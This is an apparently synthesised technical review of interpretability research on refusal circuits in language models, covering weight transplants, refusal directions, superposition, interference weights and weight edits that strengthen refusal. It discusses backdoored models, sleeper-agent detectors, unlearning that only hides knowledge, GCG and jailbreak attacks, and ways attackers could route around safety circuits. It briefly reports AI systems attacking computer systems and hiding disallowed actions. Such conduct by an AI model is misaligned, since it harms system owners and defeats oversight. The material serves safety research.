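Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested which weights transfer refusal from one model to another. They used two pairs of models, each with an aligned model that had safety training and a matching unaligned model that did not. They copied some of the aligned model's weights into the unaligned one and counted how many harmful requests the resulting model refused. They chose requests that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered.

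In both pairs, copying the MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. In the pair based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, copying all the MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals out of 30 on three benchmarks, compared with 5, 2 and 10 for attention. In a larger test on the same pair, the MLP weights produced 61 refusals out of 100 and the attention weights produced 8. The MLP weights also caused more over-refusal, with the hybrid refusing 33 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 2 for the attention weights.

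The comparison somewhat favors the MLP transplant, because MLP layers hold several times as many weights as attention layers and Zong and colleagues did not match the two transplants for size. In the second pair, the aligned model is derived from an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and the recipient is the base model, so the transplant probably transferred general instruction-following as well as safety.

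Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that raised refusals most. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, but two of the searches weaken this result. In one, no block produced any refusals on its own, and in the other, five blocks tied for first place, so a secondary count of other safe answers settled the choice. In the larger test, layers 8 to 11 alone gave 13 refusals out of 100, and layers 20 to 23 gave 11.

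The blocks also interact. On one benchmark, the eight blocks of the Llama pair produced 3 refusals in total when copied one by one, but 21 out of 30 when copied together. In the other pair, six blocks gave 24 refusals, and adding the seventh lowered this to 19. Some of these drops may be noise, since the researchers sampled the answers with some randomness and most tests had 30 prompts. In the larger test, the last block lowered refusals only from 64 to 61. The jump from 3 to 21 is less likely to be noise, and it means that a block's effect on its own does not reliably predict its effect when copied with others.

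### Where the results agree and conflict

| Study | Unit | Share selected | Layers | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Attention heads and MLP neurons | Top 3% of heads, 1% of neurons | Detection early to middle, refusal late | Ablation with random controls; patching |
| Kasliwal and colleagues | MLP neuron outputs | Top 15–20%, under 5% of all weights | 1–6 and the last | Fine-tuning the selected part, compared with the lowest-scoring part |
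| Yu and colleagues, *SafeSeek* | Attention heads and neurons | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | Not given | Ablation without random controls |
| Yu and colleagues, *SafeEvo* | MLP neurons | Under 1% | Not given | Ablation with one random control per model |
| Zong and colleagues | Whole weight matrices, by type and layer | All MLP weights, or four layers at a time | 8–11 chosen first | Transplant into an unaligned model |

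Across the ablation studies, removing a few per cent of a network's components, or less, can stop nearly all refusals. In the transplants, the best four-layer block transferred only 13 refusals out of 100. These results are compatible because refusal depends on a series of steps, so breaking one is enough to stop it, but installing it requires all of them. The transplant results are therefore more discouraging for an engineer who wants to build a safety property.

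The studies conflict over which layers matter. Kasliwal and colleagues found few important neurons in the middle of the network, where Zong and colleagues found their best block. Both used Llama-3.1-8B, though different versions, so differences in architecture can't explain the conflict. The methods are a better explanation. Zong and colleagues' transplanting shows where safety training changed the weights in a way that matters, while Kasliwal and colleagues' scores show which neurons keep a refusal going after its first words.

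The same reasoning could explain why Chu and colleagues found that detection heads matter but that transplanting attention weights did little. If the unaligned model can already pick out harmful words, safety training has little need to change its attention heads, so copying them would add little even though refusal depends on them. *SafeEvo* offers some evidence that parts of the safety circuit exist before alignment, but it can't confirm this explanation because it didn't search the attention heads.

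The difference in method also explains the conflicting results on stability. Chu and colleagues scored each neuron separately and kept the highest-scoring ones, so similar prompts gave similar lists. A mask search can return any group that has the required effect, and many groups do. A stable list therefore doesn't prove that the circuit is unique.

Models do differ, however. LLaMA-3 was the exception in the patching experiment even though Chu and colleagues treated all six models alike, so an engineer can't assume that a circuit found in one model has the same layout in another. The obvious next experiment is to run all four methods on the same pair of models, which would separate the two explanations.

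### One refusal direction or several

Many neurons can write along the same direction, so a refusal mechanism can be spread over thousands of components and still have a simple output. According to Zong and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controlled refusal in each model they studied. Suppressing it stopped the model from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Having a single direction largely control refusal also makes refusal easier to remove from any model whose weights are public.

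Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later argued that refusal occupies a cone, a region spanned by several directions that each control it. Kasliwal and colleagues also write that no single axis fully captures refusal, citing *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models Than a Single Direction* (Joad and colleagues, 2026). The older single-direction finding can still be largely right. If a mixture of refusal directions also lies in the cone, an average such as Chu and colleagues' d would work well in practice even though other directions also matter.

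This is mostly good for the gate in the running example, which adds an amount c × g along one direction and so needs only one that reliably produces refusal. Checking that the model *cannot* comply is harder, because a test that measures a single direction may miss changes along the others.

### Evidence beyond refusal

Refusal is the best-studied safety behaviour, partly because it suits these methods. Researchers can recognise a refusal from its first few words, and changing one word of a request can change whether the model refuses. Researchers can also obtain matching models with and without refusal training. Dishonesty is harder to study because false statements have no standard opening, and whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model represents as true.

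Anthropic's detectors for sleeper agents and Goodfire's probes for reward hacking can read a signal of bad behaviour, but they don't show which components compute it or whether removing those components would stop the behaviour. One *SafeSeek* experiment comes closer to a causal test. Yu and colleagues trained a backdoor into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it misclassify news articles written as poetry. Removing 0.14% of the model's neurons cut the rate of planted errors from 100% to 15%, and from 100% to 30% on articles from another source. The rest of the network then classified most of the articles correctly, so the planted circuit had been overriding an ability the model still had.

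This resembles dishonesty in that the model gave a wrong answer when it could have given the right one. But the researchers had planted the behaviour, as Anthropic's researchers had with the sleeper agents, so they had matched examples that they would not have if the deception had arisen on its own.

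## How computation is spread across a network

Researchers often describe a language model's computation as distributed, which can mean at least four things. Each makes it harder, in a different way, to edit an existing circuit, insert a new one, or certify that a circuit enforces a property on every input.

| What "distributed" means | Editing | Inserting | Certifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature spreads over many neurons | Changing one neuron barely changes the feature | A new neuron can still read the feature, as a weighted sum | The list of neurons that carry it has no clear end |
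| One neuron serves several features | A change made for one feature also affects the others | New neurons start with one job, but what they write can disturb other features | Someone has to check every role, including rare ones |
| Several routes compute the same function | Weakening one route leaves the others working | Adding a route to refusal leaves the routes to compliance in place | Someone has to find every route |
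| One function takes several layers | A change at one step may need matching changes at others | The circuit must sit after its inputs and before the layers that act on its output | Each step can fail in its own way |

Refusal shows at least two of these patterns. Blocks of layers transferred 3 refusals when copied one at a time and 21 when copied together, which is consistent with a function that requires several layers. Repeated searches of one model found refusal circuits that shared only about 41% of their neurons, so some neurons can probably substitute for others.

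### Superposition in numbers

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. Superposition has been the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons and for features spread over many neurons.

In an early experiment from the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers trained a tiny model to represent five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When features were often active together, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more of them, and in the sparsest case it arranged all five as the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by 0.31, so an active feature gives each neighbour a false reading of 0.31, which the model can remove by subtracting a constant before the ReLU. If both neighbours of an inactive feature are active,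 its false reading is 0.62, which the subtraction may not fully remove, so the arrangement works only while few features are active at once.

A real residual stream has far more room. Qwen3-4B's has 2,560 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically overlap by 1/√2,560, or about 0.02. Suppose an engineer reads the feature x while 50 unrelated features are active at strength 1. Each adds about 0.02 to the reading, with a random sign, so the total noise is about

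√50 × 0.02 ≈ 0.14

This interference is small compared with a true reading of 1, but a safety circuit has to be right far more often than most circuits. If the interference follows a bell curve and the threshold is 0.5, it alone would cause a false alarm about once in 5,700 readings. With a threshold of 0.3, it would cause one about every 63 readings. The detector in the earlier example, where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, could tolerate at most about one false alarm in 9,500 readings.

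Related features can also overlap more than random directions would. A model probably represents "writing an exploit" and "explaining how exploits work" in similar ways, and if their directions overlap by 0.3, every explanation adds 0.3 to the reading. The engineer can tilt the reading direction until it no longer overlaps with "explaining", and training a probe on data with enough explanations does this automatically. Tilting the direction away from 50 unrelated features would remove only about 2% of its squared length. But a different 50 will be active in the next conversation, and no direction can avoid overlapping with hundreds of thousands of features at once.

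Writing to the stream also causes interference. The refusal neuron described earlier adds an amount c × g along the refusal direction. With c = 10 and g = 1, it changes the reading of a typical unrelated feature by about 0.2. With c = 50, the change is about 1, as large as if that feature had switched on. This may not matter while the model is refusing. But on a harmless question with g = 0.1, the stronger neuron still shifts unrelated readings by about 0.1, as well as pushing the model towards refusal.

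### Circuits that share neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network can compute in superposition as well as store features in it. The task was to take m features, each on or off, and compute the AND of every pair, which is on only if both features are. For 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs.

The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of features is to give each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). To save neurons, an engineer can instead have each neuron add up a random subset of the features and subtract 1, so that it fires whenever at least two features in its subset are on. A later layer can then estimate whether features 7 and 31 are both on by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both. Other pairs will make some of these neurons fire, but if few features are on, most will be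 unaffected and the average will be close to the right answer. Every neuron that sums a subset is polysemantic, and no single one computes the AND of features 7 and 31. An engineer looking for the circuit that does would find a faint pattern across many neurons that also respond to other pairs.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, extended the idea from AND gates to whole networks. Its researchers showed how to compress many small networks into one large one, and found that the number that fits depends on how many parameters the small networks have, not how many neurons. A layer of width D has on the order of D² weights, and a small circuit of width d has about d² per layer, so the number of circuits grows like

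D² / d² = (D/d)²

If every circuit had its own dimensions, only D/d circuits would fit. The derivation is easy to get wrong. A June 2025 sequel, listed on LessWrong's *Comp-In-Sup* page, is subtitled "Now with Less Wrong Math", which suggests that it corrects errors in the earlier version.

The result depends on few circuits being active at the same time, and a rough estimate shows why. When one circuit is active, each of the other stored circuits responds slightly, because its reading directions overlap with the active signal by about 1/√D. What it then writes overlaps with the directions that matter by another 1/√D, so each stray path contributes about 1/D. These contributions have random signs, so T circuits with d² connections each add up to about d√T/D. With z circuits active at once, the noise on a signal of size 1 is

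noise ≈ (d/D) × √(zT)

This leaves out the reading noise from the previous example. For circuits of width 8 in a stream of 2,560 dimensions, D/d is 320 and (D/d)² is 102,400.

| Circuits stored (T) | Active at once (z) | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 102,400 | 1 | 1.00 |

With the full (D/d)² circuits, the noise is as large as the signal even when only one circuit is active. The usable number is therefore much smaller, though it grows at the same rate. If two circuits are active at once and noise of 0.2 is acceptable, this network holds about 2,000 circuits, six times as many as it could hold if they were kept separate. A network twice as wide would hold about 8,000.

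Errors also build up with depth. If each layer adds an independent error of 0.2 and nothing removes it, the error after 16 layers is about 0.8. For yes-or-no signals the network can clean up as it goes. Two neurons can compute

2 × ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.75)

which is exactly 0 for any x below 0.25 and exactly 1 for any x above 0.75, so smaller errors disappear. With noise of 0.2, about one reading in ten still strays too far in the wrong direction. A quantity such as the size of a drug dose has no correct values to snap back to, so its errors stay. This favours safety rules with yes-or-no inputs, like ReLU(x − a).

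The same estimate suggests that inserting one more circuit does little harm to the others. Going from 2,000 circuits to 2,001 raises the noise by about 0.025%, provided the new circuit's signals are no stronger than the rest. But the new circuit receives interference from all 2,000 existing circuits, and a safety circuit can tolerate less error than any of them.

The theory shows that a network can pack circuits this densely, but it is less certain that trained networks, including language models, do so. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examined a small trained model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. The model did better than it could have by computing 50 functions and ignoring the rest. But its residual stream was accidentally mixing the inputs, and the advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished when the researchers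 removed the mixing. *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* describes a network with hand-chosen weights that recognises valid pairs of first and last names. A network trained on the same task used a method that only partly matched the handcrafted one.

### Interference weights in a trained model

Suppose one component writes along a vector u and a later one reads along a vector v. The strength of their connection is the dot product u·v, which researchers call a virtual weight because no single number in the model file stores it. When a stream has more writers and readers than dimensions, many of these dot products cannot be zero, even between components that have no reason to interact. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes the resulting interference weights as a central obstacle to understanding a model's circuits in general, rather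 than explaining one answer at a time.

Their evidence came from toy models, but Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on real English text and code. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. To avoid analyzing polysemantic neurons, they replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the layer's output using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They then calculated all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, text positions, features and output scores.

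They measured two things about each weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how far the model's predictions would shift without it. For a weight w that feeds the score of one output token, this is

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives to that token. Take two weights whose sources are active, with s = 1, on one token in a thousand. One has w = 3 but points to a token with a probability of 0.0001, and the other has w = 1 and points to a token with a probability of 0.3. The smaller weight is about 230 times as effective, because the larger one promotes a word the model has already ruled out.

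A weight's helpfulness is how much the model's error rises, on average, when researchers remove that weight. If the error falls, the weight is harmful. Interference weights are those that are either irrelevant or harmful.

In one example, the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output scores is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight has any influence, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN", so there was little training pressure to remove it.

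Turner and colleagues could only partly identify interference from a weight's effectiveness. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful and the least effective did almost nothing, but the weights in between were a mix of helpful and harmful. Separating those requires measuring helpfulness directly. This takes little computation for weights that feed an output score but a lot for the others, even in a model this small. The researchers' estimates used a billion tokens of text.

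Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the model's error from 3.38 to about 3.39, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But nearly half of the weights in a larger random sample were helpful on average. By one estimate, 2.4% of the weights would keep 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million connections, more than the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that the remaining density comes from describing the model in terms of these particular tokens and features, and that a better description would be sparser.

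The pruning changed the expanded description, not the model itself, which matters most for circuit design because no edit to the original parameters is equivalent to removing one virtual weight. For example, the token "IN" writes a vector of 256 numbers, and all 4,096 output tokens read from it. An engineer who changes the vector to cancel the connection to "utions" changes most of the other connections too. A separate neuron could cancel the unwanted effect, but it would write to the same stream and cause its own interference.

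Effectiveness and helpfulness are also averages over training data, so a connection between two features that never occur together in ordinary text will score as irrelevant. Anthropic had earlier found many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If an attacker writes a prompt that activates both features, the connection will affect the model's computation.

### Redundant routes and self-repair

In 2023, DeepMind researchers reported that when they switched off one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. It appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off components at random during training and so favors networks that develop backups.

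Some self-repair happens without any backup component. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each component reads it. Suppose two attention heads write 2 and 1 along the refusal direction, and everything else in the stream has length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so later components read a refusal signal of 3/5 = 0.6. If an engineer switches off the stronger head, the signal falls to 1 and the total length to 4.12, so later components read 0.24. If the stream were still divided by 5, they would read 0.2. The rescaling therefore recovers about a tenth of the loss, even though the weaker head's output hasn't changed.

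Models also recall facts redundantly. In Part 1 of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually keeps answering correctly about a fact until someone changes many of its neurons. Most of those neurons represent related ideas, and the model recalls the fact through several interpretable paths. An engineer who wants to delete dangerous knowledge has to disable all of those paths.

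Routes can also cancel each other. One feature in the model that Turner and colleagues studied is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest direct inputs come from the token's position in the text, which seems to have nothing to do with line breaks. The attention heads also supply position information, but with the opposite sign, so the two contributions add up to a nearly constant value. An engineer who saw only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that position controls the feature. Removing just one of the two routes would make the feature depend on position.

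Redundant routes to refusal help the developer, since an attacker who disables one may find another still working, but redundant routes to a harmful answer help the attacker, who needs only one that the safety circuit does not cover. Switching off components one at a time can miss such a route if another component takes over. Testing components in pairs would catch some of these cases, but 1,000 components make 499,500 pairs, and a backup may involve more than one component.

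### The dispute over whether neurons are legible

The superposition account implies that individual neurons are poor units for understanding a model, and studies in 2023 seemed to confirm this. In a one-layer language model, raters scored the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its evidence, some of which he helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

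He also retrained the image model with a newer architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. They did not combine unrelated things, although superposition predicts that they would.

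Results from current language models were similar. Neurons in these models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's job expands in small steps. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The percentages depend on the minimum activation counted and on what qualifies as a single job, and Cammarata presents the whole account as a working hypothesis.

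In the companion paper, Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations at each step, the model's error rose by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's strong activations into roles, based on which neurons caused them and which neurons used them. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the others. Replacing neurons with simulations based on short written descriptions undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neurons.

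Shone and Dunlap reached a compatible conclusion by examining what neurons output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its output has a single function, but the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the prompts that activate it, and an automated description of its activations does not mention John.

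Two replies cast doubt on how far these results extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in error at 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model that Goodfire tested has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

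The other reply concerns the text on which researchers measure neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the Goodfire results would hold for gibberish, for tokens that make models behave strangely, and for jailbreaks. This matters for safety circuits because a small rise in average error can come from large failures on rare inputs. If a model's average error is 2, a rise of 2.9% adds 0.058 per token. That whole increase could come from one token in a hundred, if the probability of the right answer on those tokens fell about 330-fold.

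Two groups using different methods have found good evidence that most neurons have describable jobs on ordinary text, although Goodfire sells interpretability tools and nobody outside the company has yet tested the 90% figure; inneratom-ai plans to. But neurons with describable jobs would not rule out interference in the residual stream. In the ACETYLCHOLINE example, the harmful weight runs directly from an input token to an output score without passing through any neuron. It exists because 4,096 tokens have to share 256 dimensions. Neurons have to share dimensions too. Qwen3-4B has 9,728 neurons in each of its 36 layers, and all 350,208 write to a stream of 2,560 dimensions, so each can have a single clear job and still interfere with the others.

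### A change of priorities at two laboratories

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team, which announced its change in December 2025, now aims to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choosing those where interpretability researchers have an advantage. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, who leads the team, argues for measuring progress on clearly scored tasks that stand in for a real safety goal. He cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

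Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main focus had been a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what a model was representing when it acted.

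Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, and Nanda's are about which research produces checkable results. Neither team's reasons depend on neurons being uninterpretable. The change still affects circuit design, because ensuring that nothing bypasses a safety circuit requires something much closer to the complete account that both teams have stopped pursuing. A monitor is useful if it catches many failures, even if nobody knows how the rest of the model works.

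### What legible neurons would solve

If neurons are as legible as their advocates argue, an engineer could choose which ones to edit by reading descriptions of what they do, and could predict some of the side effects. For example, someone who found the "John" neuron active on requests about password cracking might weaken it to make the model less helpful to hackers, but this would also damage the model's answers about the New Testament. A description of the neuron's output would let them predict that damage before making the edit.

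Inserting circuits would also become easier. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. An engineer could therefore choose an existing neuron whose output promotes refusal and give that output to a new neuron at a different depth. In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steer a model's behaviour about as well as vectors trained for that purpose.

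Certification would remain hard because there are so many neurons to check. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, and a person who spent five seconds on each would take about 400 hours. AI agents could read the descriptions much faster, but they would also have to work out how the neurons combine, including the weak activations that the descriptions leave out. On an adversarial prompt, the important neuron might be one whose usual role seems harmless, or one acting in a rare role.

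Legible neurons may be more useful for detecting failed edits than for guaranteeing that an edit is sound. Shone and Dunlap used them to study models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The methods that generalised best seem to work like a backdoor, with the hazardous topic as the trigger. A developer who looked only at the lower test scores could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

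## Strengthening an existing circuit by editing its weights

Once engineers have located a model's refusal circuit, they can try to strengthen it. In 2026, Kasliwal and colleagues published a way to do this with masked fine-tuning, and Chu and colleagues published a way to do it with weight scaling.

### Adding the difference between two fine-tuned copies

The first method, C-Δθ, starts from the mask of MLP output units that Kasliwal and colleagues selected by attribution. For one category of request, such as crime, the engineers then do the following:

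1. They make two copies of the model.
2. They fine-tune one copy on 700 harmful prompts, each followed by a stock refusal, and the other on the same prompts, each followed by the opening of a helpful answer.
3. They use gradient masking throughout, so weights outside the mask never change.
4. They subtract the complying copy's weights (θ⁻) from the refusing copy's (θ⁺), multiply the difference by a strength α, and add the result to the original model:

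new weights = old weights + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

The subtraction removes whatever both copies learned. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50. Learning to write stock phrases of any kind raises it by 0.03 in both copies, while learning to refuse adds 0.02 and learning to comply subtracts 0.02. The weight ends at 0.55 in the refusing copy and 0.51 in the complying copy. The difference is 0.04, because the shared 0.03 cancels. With α = 2.5, the edited weight is 0.50 + 2.5 × 0.04 = 0.60.

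Trying another strength α needs no new training. Kasliwal and colleagues tested a range of values and kept the one at which the model refused harmful requests most often while refusing fewer than 10% of harmless ones, or fewer than 15% in the health and legal categories.

It is less clear what the mask selects. The paper describes each unit as one neuron's output weights but reports 4,096 units per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, where each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons. Since 4,096 is the width of the model's residual stream, the units may instead be entries of the layer's output vector, which would be harder to interpret as parts of a circuit.

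Across six models and five categories, the edited models refused 14.2% to 92.8% of harmful requests, compared with 1.0% to 64.6% before editing. Kasliwal and colleagues report over-refusal of 0.6% to 12.8%, up from at most 1.4%, but their results table also lists 15.8% for Gemma-2-9B on legal requests. The edits also increased refusals of jailbreak prompts outside the training data. On one set of these prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 32% before editing and 53% to 92% after, depending on the category of the edit. General knowledge scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original in the two models tested, but Llama's instruction-following score fell by up to 8.5 points.

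These figures come from a single run of each edit. The models wrote at most 50 tokens per answer, so an answer that began with a refusal and then went on to help would count as a refusal. The edits also affected requests outside the categories they were named for. On a small separate set of legal requests, the crime edit raised Llama's refusals from 65% to 100%, the same increase as the legal edit. An engineer who tried to change only the policy on software exploits would probably change other policies too.

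### Comparison with steering and with other masks

Plain activation steering, which adds the same vector on every prompt, made Gemma-3-4B refuse 90.2% of crime requests and 68.0% of harmless ones. With C-Δθ, the model refused 90.8% of crime requests and 2.8% of harmless ones.

Conditional steering, which adds the vector only when a detector flags the prompt, compares better with the weight edit than plain steering does. On Llama-3.1-8B, it refused 81.8% of crime requests and 1.8% of harmless ones, about as good as the edit's 83.6% and 2.6%. But it was unreliable. On Llama-3.2-1B, its crime results exactly matched those of plain steering, with 48.6% of harmless requests refused, so the detector was apparently flagging everything.

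To test whether the mask matters, Kasliwal and colleagues also trained the MLP output weights of every layer with no mask, and separately made the edit with an opposite mask made up of the lowest-scoring units. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless ones.

| Model and category | Before | No mask | Opposite mask | C-Δθ mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
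| Llama-3.1-8B, crime | 42.2 / 1.2 | 86.0 / 15.4 | 65.0 / 1.2 | 83.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hate | 61.8 / 1.4 | 79.6 / 0.8 | 74.6 / 1.0 | 83.6 / 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, health | 12.2 / 1.2 | 49.2 / 13.8 | 19.0 / 0.8 | 51.4 / 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 4.4 / 1.2 | 46.8 / 7.6 | 18.8 / 1.6 | 42.6 / 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sexual | 8.4 / 1.2 | 63.6 / 3.8 | 46.2 / 1.8 | 63.8 / 7.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, crime | 34.8 / 0.4 | 83.0 / 3.0 | 79.8 / 2.8 | 90.8 / 2.8 |
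| Gemma-3-4B, hate | 64.6 / 0.4 | 85.0 / 1.0 | 87.0 / 0.6 | 91.0 / 1.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, health | 4.6 / 0.4 | 52.4 / 12.4 | 62.6 / 26.4 | 52.2 / 9.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, legal | 1.0 / 0.4 | 34.0 / 6.4 | 27.2 / 8.2 | 36.8 / 11.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, sexual | 8.0 / 0.4 | 75.0 / 3.4 | 70.6 / 3.2 | 74.2 / 3.2 |

The mask worked best in the first row, where it cut over-refusal from 15.4% to 2.6% and reduced refusals of harmful requests by only 2.4 points. No other row shows a similar gap between the two changes. For sexual content, the mask made almost no difference on Gemma, and on Llama it nearly doubled over-refusal without increasing refusals of harmful requests. For legal requests on Gemma, it raised refusals of harmful requests by 2.8 points and over-refusal by 4.8 points.

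Even the gap in the first row, which Kasliwal and colleagues attribute to the mask, may instead come from differences in training. They trained the unmasked edit for 25 epochs on about 4,000 examples and the masked edit for 8 epochs on 700 prompts per copy.

The opposite mask is a better control because it used the same training and α. With the real mask, Llama refused harmful requests about 20 points more often on average than with the opposite mask. On Gemma the average advantage was under 4 points, and for health requests the opposite mask, which selects the lowest-scoring units, led to more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The opposite mask may have done worse on Llama only because its edit was weaker at that α, since it also caused less over-refusal in four of the five categories. Raising its α until over-refusal matched would have tested this.

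The unrestricted edit did better than the paper suggests. Kasliwal and colleagues trained all of Gemma-3-4B's linear layers and reported the result at an edit strength of α = 1.5, where the model refused 99.0% of sexual requests but also 32.2% of harmless ones. At α = 1.0, which their table also lists, it refused 83.0% and 3.6%, a better result overall than the masked edit's 74.2% and 3.2%. The unrestricted edit is harder to tune because over-refusal rises so sharply between those strengths. But the edit confined to MLP output weights also avoided this problem, and it used no circuit mask.

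### Why health and legal requests respond poorly

The health and legal prompts ask for medical advice and legal opinions, which these models usually give. Kasliwal and colleagues say the results are weak because the models represent these policy boundaries less distinctly, so the edit has less to strengthen.

The edit can work even when the initial refusal rate is low. Both models initially refused only about 8% of sexual requests, a lower rate than Llama's 12.2% for health requests, yet the edit raised their refusals of sexual requests to 63.8% and 74.2%. The edit probably worked better for sexual requests because the models could already recognise sexual content but had not connected it to refusal, whereas a request for a legal opinion looks much like any other question about the law. In terms of the running example, the signal x existed for sexual content but was blurred for legal opinions.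 Training a probe for each category would test this explanation.

C-Δθ and scaling both change what a component writes, but not the weights that determine how it responds to its input. If the component doesn't clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, neither method can correct that at the component, and a stronger edit pushes harmless requests towards refusal as well. When Kasliwal and colleagues raised the strength of the unrestricted edit on Gemma-3-4B from 1.0 to 1.5, refusals of health requests rose from 47.2% to 89.0%, and over-refusal rose from 4.2% to 40.2%.

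They also suggest that larger models recover more in these categories, but the lowest figure in the study, 14.2%, comes from Gemma-3-12B on health requests, where the smaller Gemma-3-4B reached 52.2%. The 12B model refused only 0.6% of harmless requests, so the cap on over-refusal did not limit its recovery.

### Multiplying the weights of chosen components

Chu and colleagues' method needs only the 51 pairs of prompts they used to find the circuit. They doubled the output weights of the top 3% of harmful-detection heads and the top 3% of refusal heads, and multiplied the output weights of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. At the same activation, each edited neuron adds 1.5 times as much to the residual stream as before. For each of six models, they kept whichever combination of these changes had worked best in earlier tests.

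Their main measure is the safety rate, the share of harmful requests whose answers an automated judge considers safe. They measured it under GCG, an automated attack that appends an optimised string of text to each request. When they optimised new strings against each edited model, the average safety rate was 69.7%, compared with 43.2% for the original models. (Another of their tables gives a higher figure for one model, which would raise the average to 70.7%.) LLaMA-3's rate rose from 77% to 98%, but that of Guanaco, the weakest model, rose only from 10% to 18%. The best combinations averaged about 86% in earlier tests, which did not adapt the strings to the edited models, but the 69.7% figure is a better guide to how a deployed model would fare.

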